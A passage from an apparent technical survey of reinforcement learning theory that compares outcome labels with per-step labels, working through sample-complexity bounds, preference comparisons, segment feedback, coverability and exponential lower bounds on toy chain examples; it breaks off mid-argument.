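The lower bound needs only a chain with one state and two actions per step. The good action has an average reward of $(1+\Delta)/2$, and the other has $(1-\Delta)/2$. The policy that produced the data chose between them uniformly at random, so $C_{sa}=2$. The label is $H$ with probability $R(\tau)/H$ and 0 otherwise, so its average equals the return, as required. When $\Delta$ is small, every return is close to $H/2$, so the label is 0 or $H$ with nearly equal probability and its standard deviation is about $H/2$.

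A learner can look for the good action at one step by comparing the average label of the trajectories that took A there with the average for those that took B. Each group has about $n/2$ members, so the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{H^2/4}{n/2}+\frac{H^2/4}{n/2}}=\frac{H}{\sqrt n}.$$

If the true difference $\Delta$ between actions is about $H/\sqrt n$ or less, the learner often picks the wrong action and loses $\Delta$ each time. With differences of about $H/\sqrt n$ at all $H$ steps, the total loss is of order $H\times H/\sqrt n=H^2/\sqrt n$. Keeping it below $\varepsilon$ requires on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories.

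This calculation concerns one simple method. Ren and Xie rule out better ones with Fano's inequality, which limits how reliably any method can pick the true hypothesis from a list when the hypotheses predict similar data. They select at least $e^{H/8}$ versions of the chain, any two of which disagree about the good action in at least $H/8$ steps. Telling them apart takes about $H/8$ units of information, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $n$ labels supply at most $8n\Delta^2/H$. With $\Delta=H/(16\sqrt n)$, the labels supply at most $H/32$, a quarter of what the learner needs. Any learner then loses at least $H^2/(1024\sqrt n)$ on average in at least one version. The proof covers horizons of at least 23 and samples of at least $64H^2$. It establishes how the requirement grows, but because of the constant 1,024 it gives no useful minimum for a real dataset.

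Ren and Xie describe their upper and lower bounds as matching up to logarithmic factors. One of those factors is $\log|\mathcal R|$, which is $0.69H$ on this chain because there are $2^H$ candidate reward functions. With this factor included, OPAC's guarantee on the chain is of order $H^5/\varepsilon^2$. The simple averaging method needs only $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories there, so the extra factor of $H$ comes from the guarantee rather than from the difficulty of the chain.

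### How much of the cost is noise

A label of 0 or $H$ is an extreme case. Suppose instead that each step gives a random reward of 0 or 1, with the averages given above, and that the label is the sum of these rewards. Independent errors partly cancel, so the label's standard deviation is $\sqrt H/2$ instead of $H/2$. The standard error for one step falls to $\sqrt{H/n}$, the loss falls to order $H^{3/2}/\sqrt n$, and the number of trajectories needed falls to $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. A learner with step labels can ignore the other steps when estimating each one, so its standard error is $1/\sqrt n$, its loss is of order $H/\sqrt n$, and it needs $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories.

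The table uses a tolerated loss of 1% of the maximum return, so $\varepsilon=0.1$ for ten steps and $\varepsilon=1$ for a hundred. It omits constants. For the averaging method with the least favourable gap, every figure would be about 35 times smaller.

| Label on the chain | Noise in one label | Trajectories | $H=10$ | $H=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of each step | $1/2$ | $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ | 10,000 | 10,000 |
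| Sum of the noisy step rewards | $\sqrt H/2$ | $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 0 or $H$ | $H/2$ | $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ | 1 million | 100 million |

Ren and Xie attribute the extra factor of $H$ to the compression of $H$ rewards into one number. The chain suggests a different explanation, because the gap between the top and bottom rows is $H^2$ and only one factor of $H$ comes from adding up the rewards. The other comes from a label that is far noisier than the sum. The $H^3$ bound for step labels must come from harder problems than this chain, and a lower bound for step labels cannot by itself prove that they need fewer trajectories than outcome labels. The chain does prove this, since it compares both kinds of label on the same problem. The $H^4$ lower bound does not apply when the totals are exact, as Jia and colleagues assume.

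Counting trajectories also overstates the advantage of step labels, because each trajectory then carries $H$ of them. With summed noise, the chain takes $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ outcome labels, or $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories with $H$ step labels each, which is also $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ labels. A developer who pays a fixed price per label would spend the same on labels either way. Step labels would still save money on running trajectories, which matters when a trajectory costs more than a label.

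### Comparisons between two trajectories

People often find it easier to say which of two attempts is better than to score either. The usual model of such choices, named after Bradley and Terry, gives the probability that a judge prefers $\tau$ to $\tau'$ as

$$\Pr(\tau\succ\tau')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma\,[R(\tau)-R(\tau')]}}\,,$$

where $\gamma$ sets how sharply the judge responds to a difference in return. For fixed data, Ren and Xie replace $L_3$ with the negative log-probability of the recorded choices and leave the rest of OPAC as it was. Comparisons cannot reveal a constant added to every return, but such a constant does not change which policy is best. With $n$ pairs, the guarantee is

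$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{1+\frac1\alpha}\left[H^2\sqrt{\frac{C_{sa}(\pi^\star)}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{c\,H\,C_{sa}(\pi^\star)}{n}}\right],\qquad \alpha=\frac{\gamma^2}{2}\min_{|w|\le H}\frac{e^{\gamma w}}{(1+e^{\gamma w})^2},$$

up to logarithms. Ren and Xie treat $\alpha$ and $c$ as constants of the preference model, but both depend on $\gamma H$. For $\gamma=1$, $1/\alpha$ is about $2e^H$, which multiplies the number of pairs by 44,000 at ten steps and by $5\times10^{43}$ at a hundred. When one return exceeds the other by 10, the judge picks the worse trajectory only once in 22,000 comparisons. A difference of 10 then looks almost the same as a difference of 12.

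Jia and colleagues obtain a similar result by fitting the reward function with maximum likelihood. Their error bound has the factor $V_{\max}e^{2V_{\max}}$, where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, so the number of pairs grows like $V_{\max}^2e^{4V_{\max}}$. They attribute the exponential to the Bradley–Terry model rather than to a weakness in the proof. It is a worst case, though, and comparisons between trajectories with similar returns can avoid it. In a 100-step chain where good actions earn 1 and bad ones earn 0, two trajectories from a coin-flipping policy have returns within 1 of each other about 17% of the time. Those comparisons are informative even though returns range from 0 to 100. The exponential also disappears if judges respond to the share of the maximum return. Then $\gamma=1/H$, $1/\alpha$ is about $10H^2$, and Ren and Xie's bound is of order $H^6/\varepsilon^2$.

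For a learner that explores, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that about $C_{cov}H^2/\varepsilon^2$ rounds suffice, where $C_{cov}$ is the coverability. Each round collects $H$ pairs, for a total of $C_{cov}H^3/\varepsilon^2$, the same rate as for their algorithm with numerical outcome labels. This rate assumes returns between 0 and 1, and if step rewards can be as large as 1, $H^3$ becomes $H^5$. The rate also omits a constant that depends on how sharply the judge responds, so it does not show how a wide range of returns would affect the number of pairs needed.

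Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method for training language models, uses comparisons without fitting a separate reward function. Given preferred trajectories $\tau_+$ and rejected ones $\tau_-$, it chooses the policy that maximizes

$$\sum_{(\tau_+,\tau_-)}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(\tau_+)}{\pi_{ref}(\tau_+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(\tau_-)}{\pi_{ref}(\tau_-)}\right),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac1{1+e^{-x}},$$

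where $\pi_{ref}$ is the policy that produced the pairs, $\pi(\tau)$ is the product of the policy's action probabilities along $\tau$, and $\beta$ here sets the penalty for departing from $\pi_{ref}$. Jia and colleagues bound the shortfall, measured by return minus this penalty, by

$$H^{3/2}\,V_{\max}\,e^{2V_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}C_{sa}(\pi)\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

up to a constant. Earlier analyses generally paid for trajectory coverage. The proof requires deterministic transitions and a set $\Pi$ that contains the best policy for the penalized objective. It also requires that no candidate's probability for a trajectory differ from the reference policy's by more than a factor of $e^{V_{\max}/\beta}$. That factor can be enormous when $\beta$ is small, but it does not enter the bound. Jia and colleagues point to robotics as a field where these conditions can hold and the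 gain over trajectory coverage is real.

### Labels on segments

A compromise between one label per attempt and one per step is to have a judge score each stretch of a drive or each stage of a task. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) divide every attempt into $m$ equal segments with one label each. They measure the regret of a learner that explores, which is its total shortfall from the best policy over $K$ attempts. They find that the value of extra labels depends on what a label records.

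When each label is the sum of the segment's noisy step rewards, the best achievable regret does not depend on $m$, up to logarithmic factors. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend this result to large problems whose rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features. With known transitions, the regret is of order $d\sqrt{HK}$ for every $m$, with a matching lower bound.

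This is compatible with the chain, where moving from a summed label to step labels saved a factor of $H$, because the theorems compare the hardest problems at each $m$. In some problems, step labels add nothing. Suppose a learner faces the same choice at all $H$ steps and repeats one action throughout. The total divided by $H$ then has exactly the same noise as the average of $H$ separate labels. In the chain, the learner faces a new choice at every step, so it cannot average this way.

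With binary labels the result reverses. The judge gives a thumbs-up with probability $\sigma(x)$, where $x$ is the segment's total reward, and the regret of Du and colleagues' algorithm contains the factor

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{2m}\right),$$

with step rewards between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$. For $H=100$ and $r_{\max}=1$, this factor is about $5\times10^{21}$ with a single label, 148 with ten labels and 1.6 with a label at every step. Their lower bound has nearly the same exponent, so a better algorithm could not remove it. Over a long segment the total reward can be so high or so low that the judge gives the same answer almost every time, whichever action the learner tried.

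The trouble comes from the curve $\sigma$ flattening at both ends, as it does for pairwise comparisons, and not from having only one bit per label. Ren and Xie's label of 0 or $H$ also carries one bit, but it requires only polynomially many trajectories because its probability rises linearly with the return. The same is therefore true of a success label whose average is the quantity the learner wants to maximize, provided that this quantity is a sum of step rewards.

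Liu and colleagues also let the learner choose where to cut each trajectory. Their bound for binary labels is best with equal segments, and adapting the cuts to the states and actions changes it only by logarithmic factors. Because this is an upper bound for one algorithm, another algorithm might gain from uneven cuts.

### Horizons in the thousands

Long tasks are easier to compare when the tolerated loss $\varepsilon$ is written as a share $u$ of the maximum return $H$, so that $\varepsilon=uH$. Ren and Xie's rate for outcome labels, $H^4/\varepsilon^2$, then becomes $H^2/u^2$, and the lower bound for step labels becomes $H/u^2$. For $H=1{,}000$ and $u=0.1$, these are 100 million and 100,000 trajectories. If one attempt takes an hour of computing, 10,000 machines would need almost fourteen months for the outcome labels and ten hours for the step labels. Even when a theorem rules out exponential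 growth, outcome labels can therefore require a thousand times as many trajectories as a given project can collect, although particular problems may need far fewer than these worst-case rates.

A developer can shorten the horizon by treating several actions as one decision, but this worsens coverage. In the chain, combining ten successive choices into one reduces $H$ from 1,000 to 100 and raises $C_{sa}$ from 2 to 1,024. The product $H^2C_{sa}$, which determines how many trajectories are required at a fixed $u$, rises from 2 million to about 10 million.

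## Proofs for learners that gather their own data

The guarantees for fixed data assume that the recorded trajectories already cover the best policy. A learner that explores must choose and collect such trajectories itself, before it knows which steps earn reward.

When each step has a reward label, a learner can explore well by counting how often it has tried each action in each state. If it has tried an action $n$ times in a state, it can add a bonus of about $1/\sqrt n$ to the action's estimated reward there. The bonus leads the learner to favor rarely tried actions, and it shrinks as the learner tries them. The bonuses add up along a trajectory just as rewards do, so the learner can plan with them by dynamic programming, working backwards from the last step.

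With outcome labels, counts can mislead. If a learner in the ten-step chain has always played opposite actions at steps 9 and 10, all its counts are high, yet playing A at both steps could add 0.2 or nothing. A single trajectory would show which, but the counts don't reveal that it is worth trying, because the uncertainty is about a combination of steps.

### Small state spaces

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, studied problems with $S$ states and $A$ actions, where $S$ and $A$ are small enough to list. Each state and action has a fixed average reward between 0 and 1, and the label is the sum of the noisy rewards along the trajectory. If the vector $x(\tau)$ records how often a trajectory visits each state and action, the label is $x(\tau)\cdot r$ plus noise, and least squares gives an estimate of $r$. The uncertainty about the value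 of a policy $\pi$ is then proportional to

$$\sqrt{x_\pi^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}x_\pi}\,,\qquad \Lambda=\lambda I+\sum_{\text{past }\tau}x(\tau)\,x(\tau)^{\top},$$

where $x_\pi$ is the policy's average visit vector and $\lambda$ a small constant. In the chain, this quantity is large for a policy that plays A at both of the last steps and small for one that plays opposite actions, as it should be.

An optimistic learner would follow the policy with the highest sum of estimated value and uncertainty. When the learner knows the transition probabilities, its regret over $K$ attempts is of order $SAH\sqrt K$, ignoring logarithms. But the uncertainty term is a square root that doesn't split into one term per step, so dynamic programming cannot find this policy, and maximizing this type of objective is NP-hard in general.

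Efroni and colleagues use Thompson sampling to avoid the problem. Before each attempt, the learner adds random noise to its estimated rewards, with covariance proportional to $\Lambda^{-1}$, and plans as if the noisy estimates were correct. The noise is large in exactly the directions that the totals do not determine. In the chain, it often raises one of the two rewards in an opposite pair and lowers the other, which can make A-A or B-B look best. The learner observes every transition, so it can estimate the transition probabilities from ordinary counts. With unknown transitions, the regret is of order $S^2A^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt K$, and each attempt takes polynomial computing time.

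A regret of $c\sqrt K$ over $K$ attempts is an average shortfall of $c/\sqrt K$, so about $c^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts bring the average down to $\varepsilon$. The number of attempts is therefore polynomial in the horizon in all these results, although $S^4A^3H^3/\varepsilon^2$ is very large even for a modest number of states.

### Success or failure as the only label

The label can also be a single bit. In *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) assume that a trajectory $\tau$ succeeds with probability $\sigma(w\cdot\phi(\tau))$, where $\phi(\tau)$ is a known list of $d$ features, $w$ is an unknown vector of weights and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The goal is to maximize the number of successes.

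This objective is not a sum of step rewards, even when the score $w\cdot\phi(\tau)$ is. The best policy may depend on how the attempt has gone so far: taking risks is better when the score is low, because the curve bends upwards there, and avoiding them is better when the score is high. Chatterji and colleagues still prove regret of order $\sqrt K$ for an optimistic algorithm. The bound contains a factor $\sqrt\kappa$, where $\kappa$ measures how flat the curve can become and is roughly $e^B$ for scores between $-B$ and $B$. For $B=10$, $\kappa$ is about 22,000, and the number of attempts needed for a given guarantee grows in proportion to $\kappa$. The same flattening is why learning from binary labels on long segments required so many labels.

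They do not guarantee that the optimistic policy can be computed in reasonable time. A variant that runs in polynomial time has regret of order $K^{2/3}$ and needs two more assumptions. The features must be sums over steps, and for every direction in feature space, some policy must produce trajectories whose average features have at least a fixed positive component in that direction. Read literally, the second condition excludes the simplest encoding, which has one coordinate for each combination of step, state and action. Shifting reward from one step to another, which also makes the condition of Xu and colleagues fail, changes no trajectory's score, so every policy's average features have zero component in that direction. Smaller encodings can satisfy the condition. In the chain, one coordinate per step, positive for A and negative for B, is enough.

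### Large state spaces with linear rewards

Bounds that grow with the number of states are useless when there are too many states to visit. In *Near-Optimal Regret in Linear MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, Cassel, Luo and colleagues (2024) prove bounds that depend on the number of features instead. They assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features of the state and action, and the label is again the noisy sum of step rewards. Their better algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{d^5H^7K}$, which does not depend on the number of states.

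It also perturbs the fitted rewards with random noise. A single draw makes the learner optimistic only with constant probability, which complicated the earlier proof. Cassel and colleagues draw about $\log(K/\delta)$ sets of noise, plan once with each, and follow the plan with the highest estimated value. With high probability at least one of the plans is optimistic, and the extra draws increase computation by only a logarithmic factor.

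### The exact price when rewards can change

Lancewicki and Mansour (2025), in *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, return to small state spaces but let an adversary change the rewards before every attempt. They measure regret against the best fixed policy in hindsight. With known transitions, they prove a regret bound of order $H^2\sqrt{SAK}$ and a matching lower bound, provided $SA\ge H^2$. The best possible rate with step labels is $H\sqrt{SAK}$. For ten steps, 1,000 states, two actions and a tolerated loss of 10% of the maximum return, these rates correspond to 20 million attempts with outcome labels and 200,000 with step labels, ignoring constants.

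Du and colleagues found no such penalty for summed labels. The difference is probably due to the adversary, which can make the rewards at all steps rise and fall together, so the total can fluctuate by order $H$ instead of $\sqrt H$.

The algorithm rests on a simple observation about credit assignment. Learners usually compare actions by $Q^\pi_h(s,a)$, the average reward still to come after action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, which an outcome label does not reveal. Lancewicki and Mansour use the average of the whole return instead:

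$$U^\pi_h(s,a)=\mathbb E_\pi\bigl[R(\tau)\mid s_h=s,\,a_h=a\bigr]=Q^\pi_h(s,a)+W^\pi_h(s).$$

The extra term $W$ is the average reward earned before reaching $s$. It does not depend on $a$, because the policy is memoryless. For the coin-flipper in the chain, the average return is 0.55 after a good action at any step and 0.45 after a bad one. The difference of 0.1 is exactly what the good action contributes.

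Whenever the learner reaches a state and action, it can estimate $U$ by dividing the total by the probability of reaching them. In the chain, this means multiplying by 2, whereas importance sampling over whole trajectories multiplied by 1,024. The learner then shifts probability towards actions with higher estimates, with an added bonus for exploration. When it must also learn the transitions, the regret is of order $H^3S\sqrt{AK}$, which improves on an earlier bound of $H^5S^6A^{5/2}\sqrt K$ for the same setting.

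| Work | What the label depends on | Transitions | Regret over $K$ attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues | Sum of fixed step rewards, plus noise | Unknown | $S^2A^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt K$ |
| Chatterji and colleagues | Success, by a logistic curve of the score | Unknown | order $\sqrt K$, with a factor $\sqrt\kappa$ |
| Cassel and colleagues | Sum of step rewards linear in $d$ features, plus noise | Unknown, linear | $\sqrt{d^5H^7K}$ |
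| Lancewicki and Mansour | Sum of step rewards that may change every time | Known | $H^2\sqrt{SAK}$ |
| Lancewicki and Mansour | The same | Unknown | $H^3S\sqrt{AK}$ |

The rows are not quite directly comparable because Efroni and colleagues assume that rewards and transitions are the same at every step. Letting them vary would multiply their bound by $H^2$.

### Coverability and completeness

Chen and colleagues drop both the small state space and the linear rewards. Their learner has a set $\mathcal R$ of candidate reward functions and a set $\mathcal F$ of candidate value functions, which can be as general as neural networks. The difficulty of the problem enters through its coverability,

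$$C_{cov}=\min_{\mu_1,\dots,\mu_H}\;\max_{h}\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\sup_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi_h(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}\,,$$

where $\mu_h$ ranges over all distributions of states and actions at step $h$. The learner never needs to know the distributions that attain the minimum.

In the chain, spreading $\mu_h$ evenly over the two actions gives $C_{cov}=2$ at any length. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, $C_{cov}$ is at most $SA$, but it can be far smaller. Suppose a shop makes one of five offers to each customer, and no offer affects who comes in next. Then $C_{cov}$ is at most 5, even if the number of possible customers is infinite. Coverability also does not depend on the reward function, however complicated it is.

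The other condition is Bellman completeness. One step of dynamic programming turns a candidate value function $f$ and a candidate reward $R$ into

$$(\mathcal T_R f)_h(s,a)=R_h(s,a)+\mathbb E_{s'}\Bigl[\max_{a'}f_{h+1}(s',a')\Bigr],$$

the immediate reward plus the best value that $f$ promises from the next state. Completeness requires that for every $f\in\mathcal F$ and $R\in\mathcal R$ the result lies in a set $\mathcal G$ that the learner also has at its disposal. Realizability, which Chen and colleagues assume too, only asks that the sets contain the true reward and the optimal value function $Q^\star$. A larger $\mathcal F$ can never spoil realizability, but each new candidate brings new results that $\mathcal G$ has to contain, so it can spoil completeness.

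### Fitting values and rewards together

The algorithm resembles OPAC, Ren and Xie's method for fixed data, with the sign of one term reversed. It keeps OPAC's losses for fitting the totals, here $L_{RM}(R)$, and for consistency from step to step, here $L_{BE}(f,R)$, which uses $\mathcal G$ to remove the unavoidable error. OPAC looks for the least favourable value function that fits the data. Chen and colleagues look for the most favourable one:

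$$(f,R)=\arg\max_{f\in\mathcal F,\;R\in\mathcal R}\;\lambda\max_a f_1(s_1,a)-L_{BE}(f,R)-L_{RM}(R),$$

with $\lambda$ setting the weight of optimism. The learner takes the policy $\pi$ that always picks the action $f$ rates highest. It then runs $H$ attempts. In attempt $h$ it follows $\pi$ for the first $h$ steps and a fixed memoryless policy $\pi_{ref}$ for the rest. It adds the results to its data and starts the next round.

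In each round, the true pair $(Q^\star,R^\star)$ fits the data well, so the pair chosen by the maximization must predict a return about as high as the best policy's, or higher. If $\pi$ achieves the predicted return, it is nearly optimal. Otherwise, $f$ or $R$ must be wrong somewhere that $\pi$ goes, and the new attempts provide data on the error there. Coverability limits how often the learner can find large errors in places that its earlier data did not cover.

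Switching to $\pi_{ref}$ is what localizes the errors in the rewards. Let $D_h$ be the error of the fitted reward at step $h$, and $\bar D_h(s)$ the average error that $\pi_{ref}$ would accumulate from state $s$ at step $h$ to the end. Attempts that switch after step $h$ have an average total error, given their first $h$ steps, of $D_1+\dots+D_h+\bar D_{h+1}(s_{h+1})$. For those that switch one step earlier it is $D_1+\dots+D_{h-1}+\bar D_h(s_h)$. If the fitted totals are accurate on both kinds of attempt, both sums are close to zero, and so is their difference:

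$$D_h+\bar D_{h+1}(s_{h+1})-\bar D_h(s_h)\approx 0.$$

As in the proof for fixed data, the error at each step is a difference between two numbers assigned to states, and these errors cancel when summed along a whole trajectory. Because the relation concerns single steps, extending it to later policies introduces a dependence on $C_{cov}$ but not on a ratio between whole trajectories.

For returns between 0 and 1, the algorithm needs about

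$$\frac{C_{cov}\,d\,H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

attempts, where $d$ stands for the logarithmic size of the candidate sets, roughly their number of parameters. GOLF, the comparable algorithm for step labels, needs a factor of about $H$ less. The $H$ attempts in each round account for the difference. Chen and colleagues conclude that under bounded coverability the two kinds of label are almost equivalent statistically, though the same paper proves an exponential gap for problems that are easy by a different measure.

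The guarantee is sensitive to errors in the candidate sets. If the best candidates have error $\varepsilon_{app}$, the final policy may lose a further $C_{cov}H^2\varepsilon_{app}$, up to a logarithmic factor. With $C_{cov}=2$ and $H=100$ steps, $C_{cov}H^2$ is 20,000.

### A trap for learners that fit the reward first

For fixed data, Jia and colleagues could fit the rewards and then hand them to any suitable algorithm for step labels. A learner that explores cannot always separate the two stages, as Chen and colleagues show with a problem of only two steps. The action at step 1 makes no difference. At step 2 the learner chooses A or B, and it considers two reward functions:

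| Reward function | Step 1 | Step 2, A | Step 2, B | Total with A | Total with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Rival | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

A is better, but both functions predict 0.39 for B. As long as the learner plays only B, both functions fit the totals equally well, so a regression may return the rival function every time.

Suppose it does, and that the learner treats the rival's step rewards as if they were real step labels and passes them to GOLF. GOLF discards value functions whose accumulated squared error is too large, and follows the surviving one that promises most. Completeness forces the set to contain four candidates, one for each way of combining the two reward functions:

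| Rewards used at step 1 and step 2 | Promised return | Choice at step 2 | Squared error per trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, true | 0.40 | A | 0.08 |
| Rival, true | 0.20 | A | 0.04 |
| True, rival | 0.59 | B | 0.04 |
| Rival, rival | 0.39 | B | 0 |

At the start all four candidates remain, and the learner follows the one that predicts 0.59, so it plays B. Each trajectory adds to that candidate's error, but it adds at least as much to the errors of both candidates whose best action is A. By the time GOLF discards the candidate that predicts 0.59, it has discarded those two as well. The best action under the remaining candidate is also B, so the learner never tries A and loses 0.01 in every attempt, however long it runs.

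Joint fitting avoids this. Even if every trajectory so far had ended in B, the true reward paired with its own value function would fit the data perfectly and predict 0.40, while the rival reward paired with its own value function would predict 0.39. After about $5\lambda$ trajectories, the pairs that predict 0.59 have errors too large for the maximization to select them. It then selects the true pair, the learner plays A, and the return of 0.40 contradicts the rival's prediction of 0.38 for A.

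The example shows that one way of separating the stages fails, but it doesn't rule out others. A learner that sometimes chose at random would soon play A and escape. Random choices are a poor remedy in general, though, because in some problems a learner reaches the informative states only after a long run of correct actions, which random choices rarely produce.

### When each action has a certain result

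If the transitions are deterministic, so that an action in a given state always leads to the same next state, the learner can do without separate candidates for the reward. The optimal value function then satisfies $Q^\star_h(s_h,a_h)=R^\star_h(s_h,a_h)+V^\star_{h+1}(s_{h+1})$ exactly, where $V^\star_h(s)=\max_a Q^\star_h(s,a)$ and $V^\star_{H+1}=0$. Solving for the reward and adding up the steps gives

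$$R^\star(\tau)=\sum_{h=1}^H\bigl[Q^\star_h(s_h,a_h)-V^\star_{h+1}(s_{h+1})\bigr]=V^\star_1(s_1)-\sum_{h=1}^H\bigl[V^\star_h(s_h)-Q^\star_h(s_h,a_h)\bigr].$$

A trajectory's return is the best attainable return minus the value lost by each action. In the chain, a trajectory with six good actions earns $1-4\times0.1=0.6$, because each of the other four loses 0.1. Every candidate value function therefore predicts a return for every trajectory, and the learner can fit it directly to the outcome labels. The learner picks the function $f$ that maximizes $\lambda\max_a f_1(s_1,a)$ minus the squared errors of these predictions, follows the resulting policy for one attempt, and repeats.

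With random transitions this would go wrong, because even the true value function would mispredict totals whenever the next state was better or worse than average. Least squares could then favour a false candidate that varies less between states. The set $\mathcal G$ is used to subtract this unavoidable error, and it is the reason for assuming completeness. Deterministic transitions don't cause this error, so Chen and colleagues need only assume that $\mathcal F$ contains $Q^\star$. The labels and the starting state may still be random. The bound for this case is of order $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, and it uses a version of coverability, averaged over starting states, that is never smaller than $C_{cov}$.

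### Computing time

The general algorithm has to solve a max-min problem in every round. The learner maximizes over $f$ and $R$, and evaluating each pair requires a minimization over $\mathcal G$. No efficient method is known for general candidate sets, and the theorem's bound covers only the number of attempts, leaving out this computation. Chen and colleagues point out that algorithms for step labels with general function approximation commonly rely on equally intractable subproblems, so the difficulty does not come from outcome labels.

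The deterministic version replaces the max-min problem with a single maximization, which is easier to approximate in practice. But when $f$ is a neural network, there is still no proof that training would find the maximum. Proofs that cover both the number of attempts and the computing time exist for the more restricted settings of Efroni and colleagues, Cassel and colleagues, and Lancewicki and Mansour. In those settings, the learner can list the states or knows features in which rewards and transitions are linear.

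## Proofs that outcome labels can fail exponentially

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the outcome is a sum of step rewards, and all the bounds that use coverage or coverability are useless when those numbers are exponentially large. Without these conditions, learning from outcome labels can require exponentially many trajectories, even in very small problems.

### From a sum to a product

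The next example keeps the ten-step chain and its coin-flipping behaviour policy but replaces the sum with the all-success product, which is 1 if all ten actions are good and 0 otherwise. The objective is therefore now to maximize the probability that all ten actions are good. The best policy is still to take the good action everywhere, and $C_{sa}$ is still 2.

A coin-flip trajectory is perfect with probability 1/1,024, so the chance that ten of them include a perfect one is just under 1%. If none is perfect, all ten outcome labels are 0, and together they rule out at most ten of the 1,024 possible answers. With step labels, ten trajectories are almost always enough to identify the answer. At any one step, the good action is missing from all ten with probability 1/1,024, so the chance that it is missing at one or more of the ten steps is also just under 1%. As before, a single trajectory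 with step labels is enough if the learner knows that exactly one action is good at each step.

Ren and Xie prove that no offline algorithm can avoid the exponential cost. Their proof compares two versions of the chain with different correct sequences. The labels differ only on trajectories that match one of these two sequences exactly, and the coin-flipper produces such a trajectory with probability $2\cdot2^{-H}$. Until it does, the learner has the same data in both versions. Its most likely action must then be wrong at some step in at least one version, where it takes the good action at that step with probability at most ½ and so succeeds at most half the time. In the worse of the two versions, the average shortfall is therefore

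$$\mathbb E\bigl[J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\bigr]\;\ge\;\tfrac14\Bigl(1-\frac{n}{2^{H-1}}\Bigr).$$

The shortfall stays at 1/8 or more as long as $n\le2^{H-2}$, which is 256 trajectories for ten steps and about $3\times10^{14}$ for fifty.

A direct count gives a stronger result for this chain. Suppose that all $2^H$ sequences are equally likely to be correct. A learner that knows the labels of $m$ different sequences has found the correct one with probability $m/2^H$, and otherwise it can only guess among the rest, so its chance of success is at most $(m+1)/2^H$. After a million trajectories on the fifty-step chain, this is about one in a billion. Exploration doesn't help either, because the label of a failed sequence doesn't show whether any of its steps were right. The bound therefore holds even if the learner chooses the sequences itself.

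The severity of the exponential depends on the behaviour policy. If that policy takes the good action with probability $p$ at each step, a perfect trajectory appears about once in $p^{-H}$ attempts. For a hundred steps, that is once in 38,000 attempts at $p=0.9$ but once in 2.7 attempts at $p=0.99$. In this chain, one success reveals the good action at every step, so few outcome labels are needed when the data come from a policy that already succeeds fairly often.

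### Why the sufficiency theorem does not help here

Jia and colleagues' theorem requires the total reward to be a sum of per-step rewards that each depend only on the current state and action. The product chain doesn't meet this requirement, because the right action at step 10 earns a reward of 1 only if the first nine actions were right, and the state at step 10 doesn't record whether they were.

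Adding a flag to the state fixes this. The flag starts at 1 and drops permanently to 0 at the first wrong action. The outcome then equals a single reward of 1, which the learner earns by taking the good action at step 10 while the flag is still 1. This is an ordinary additive reward, so the theorem applies. But the coin-flipper reaches step 10 with the flag at 1 in only one trajectory out of 512, and takes the good action in half of those. The best policy does both every time, so the ratio is 1,024.

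| What the state contains | Is the outcome a sum of step rewards? | $C_{sa}$, ten steps | $C_{sa}$, $H$ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step number | No | 2 | 2 |
| Step number and flag | Yes | 1,024 | $2^H$ |
| All actions so far | Yes | 1,024 | $2^H$ |

The two theorems are therefore compatible. The sufficiency theorem doesn't apply in the first row, and in the other two rows it applies but permits an exponential number of trajectories.

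The last row matters because the learner cannot see the flag. If it could, it would know at which step the first mistake occurred, and that is a kind of step label. A learner that explores could then fix the chain one step at a time, and coverability would be at most 4, because the flag has two values and there are two actions. The learner can see the list of past actions, and from it can compute the flag for any candidate answer. But each of the 1,024 action sequences now ends in a different situation, so coverability is exponential too.

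Taking logarithms to turn the product into a sum doesn't help the learner, because nearly every label is 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity whether the trajectory contains one mistake or ten.

### Two steps whose rewards hide each other

An exponential gap requires neither a long horizon nor a product. Chen and colleagues prove one for a family of problems with two steps, known transitions and additive rewards. The rewards are generalized linear functions, which apply a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of $d$ features with unknown weights. With step labels, existing algorithms come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy after about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts. With outcome labels, any algorithm needs exponentially many attempts in $d$ to come within 0.1 of the best policy with probability at least ¾.

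The proof shows that the outcome problem is as hard as a ReLU bandit. ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function $\max(0,x)$, and the bandit is a one-step problem whose reward stays flat until the action is close enough to a hidden direction. A small example shows how adding two informative rewards can produce such a plateau. Let $\theta$ be an unknown direction in $d$ dimensions, written as a vector of length 1. At step 1 the learner chooses a direction $a$, and $x=\theta\cdot a$ measures how well it is aligned with $\theta$, from $-1$ to 1. Step 2 offers no choice, but its reward also depends on $a$:

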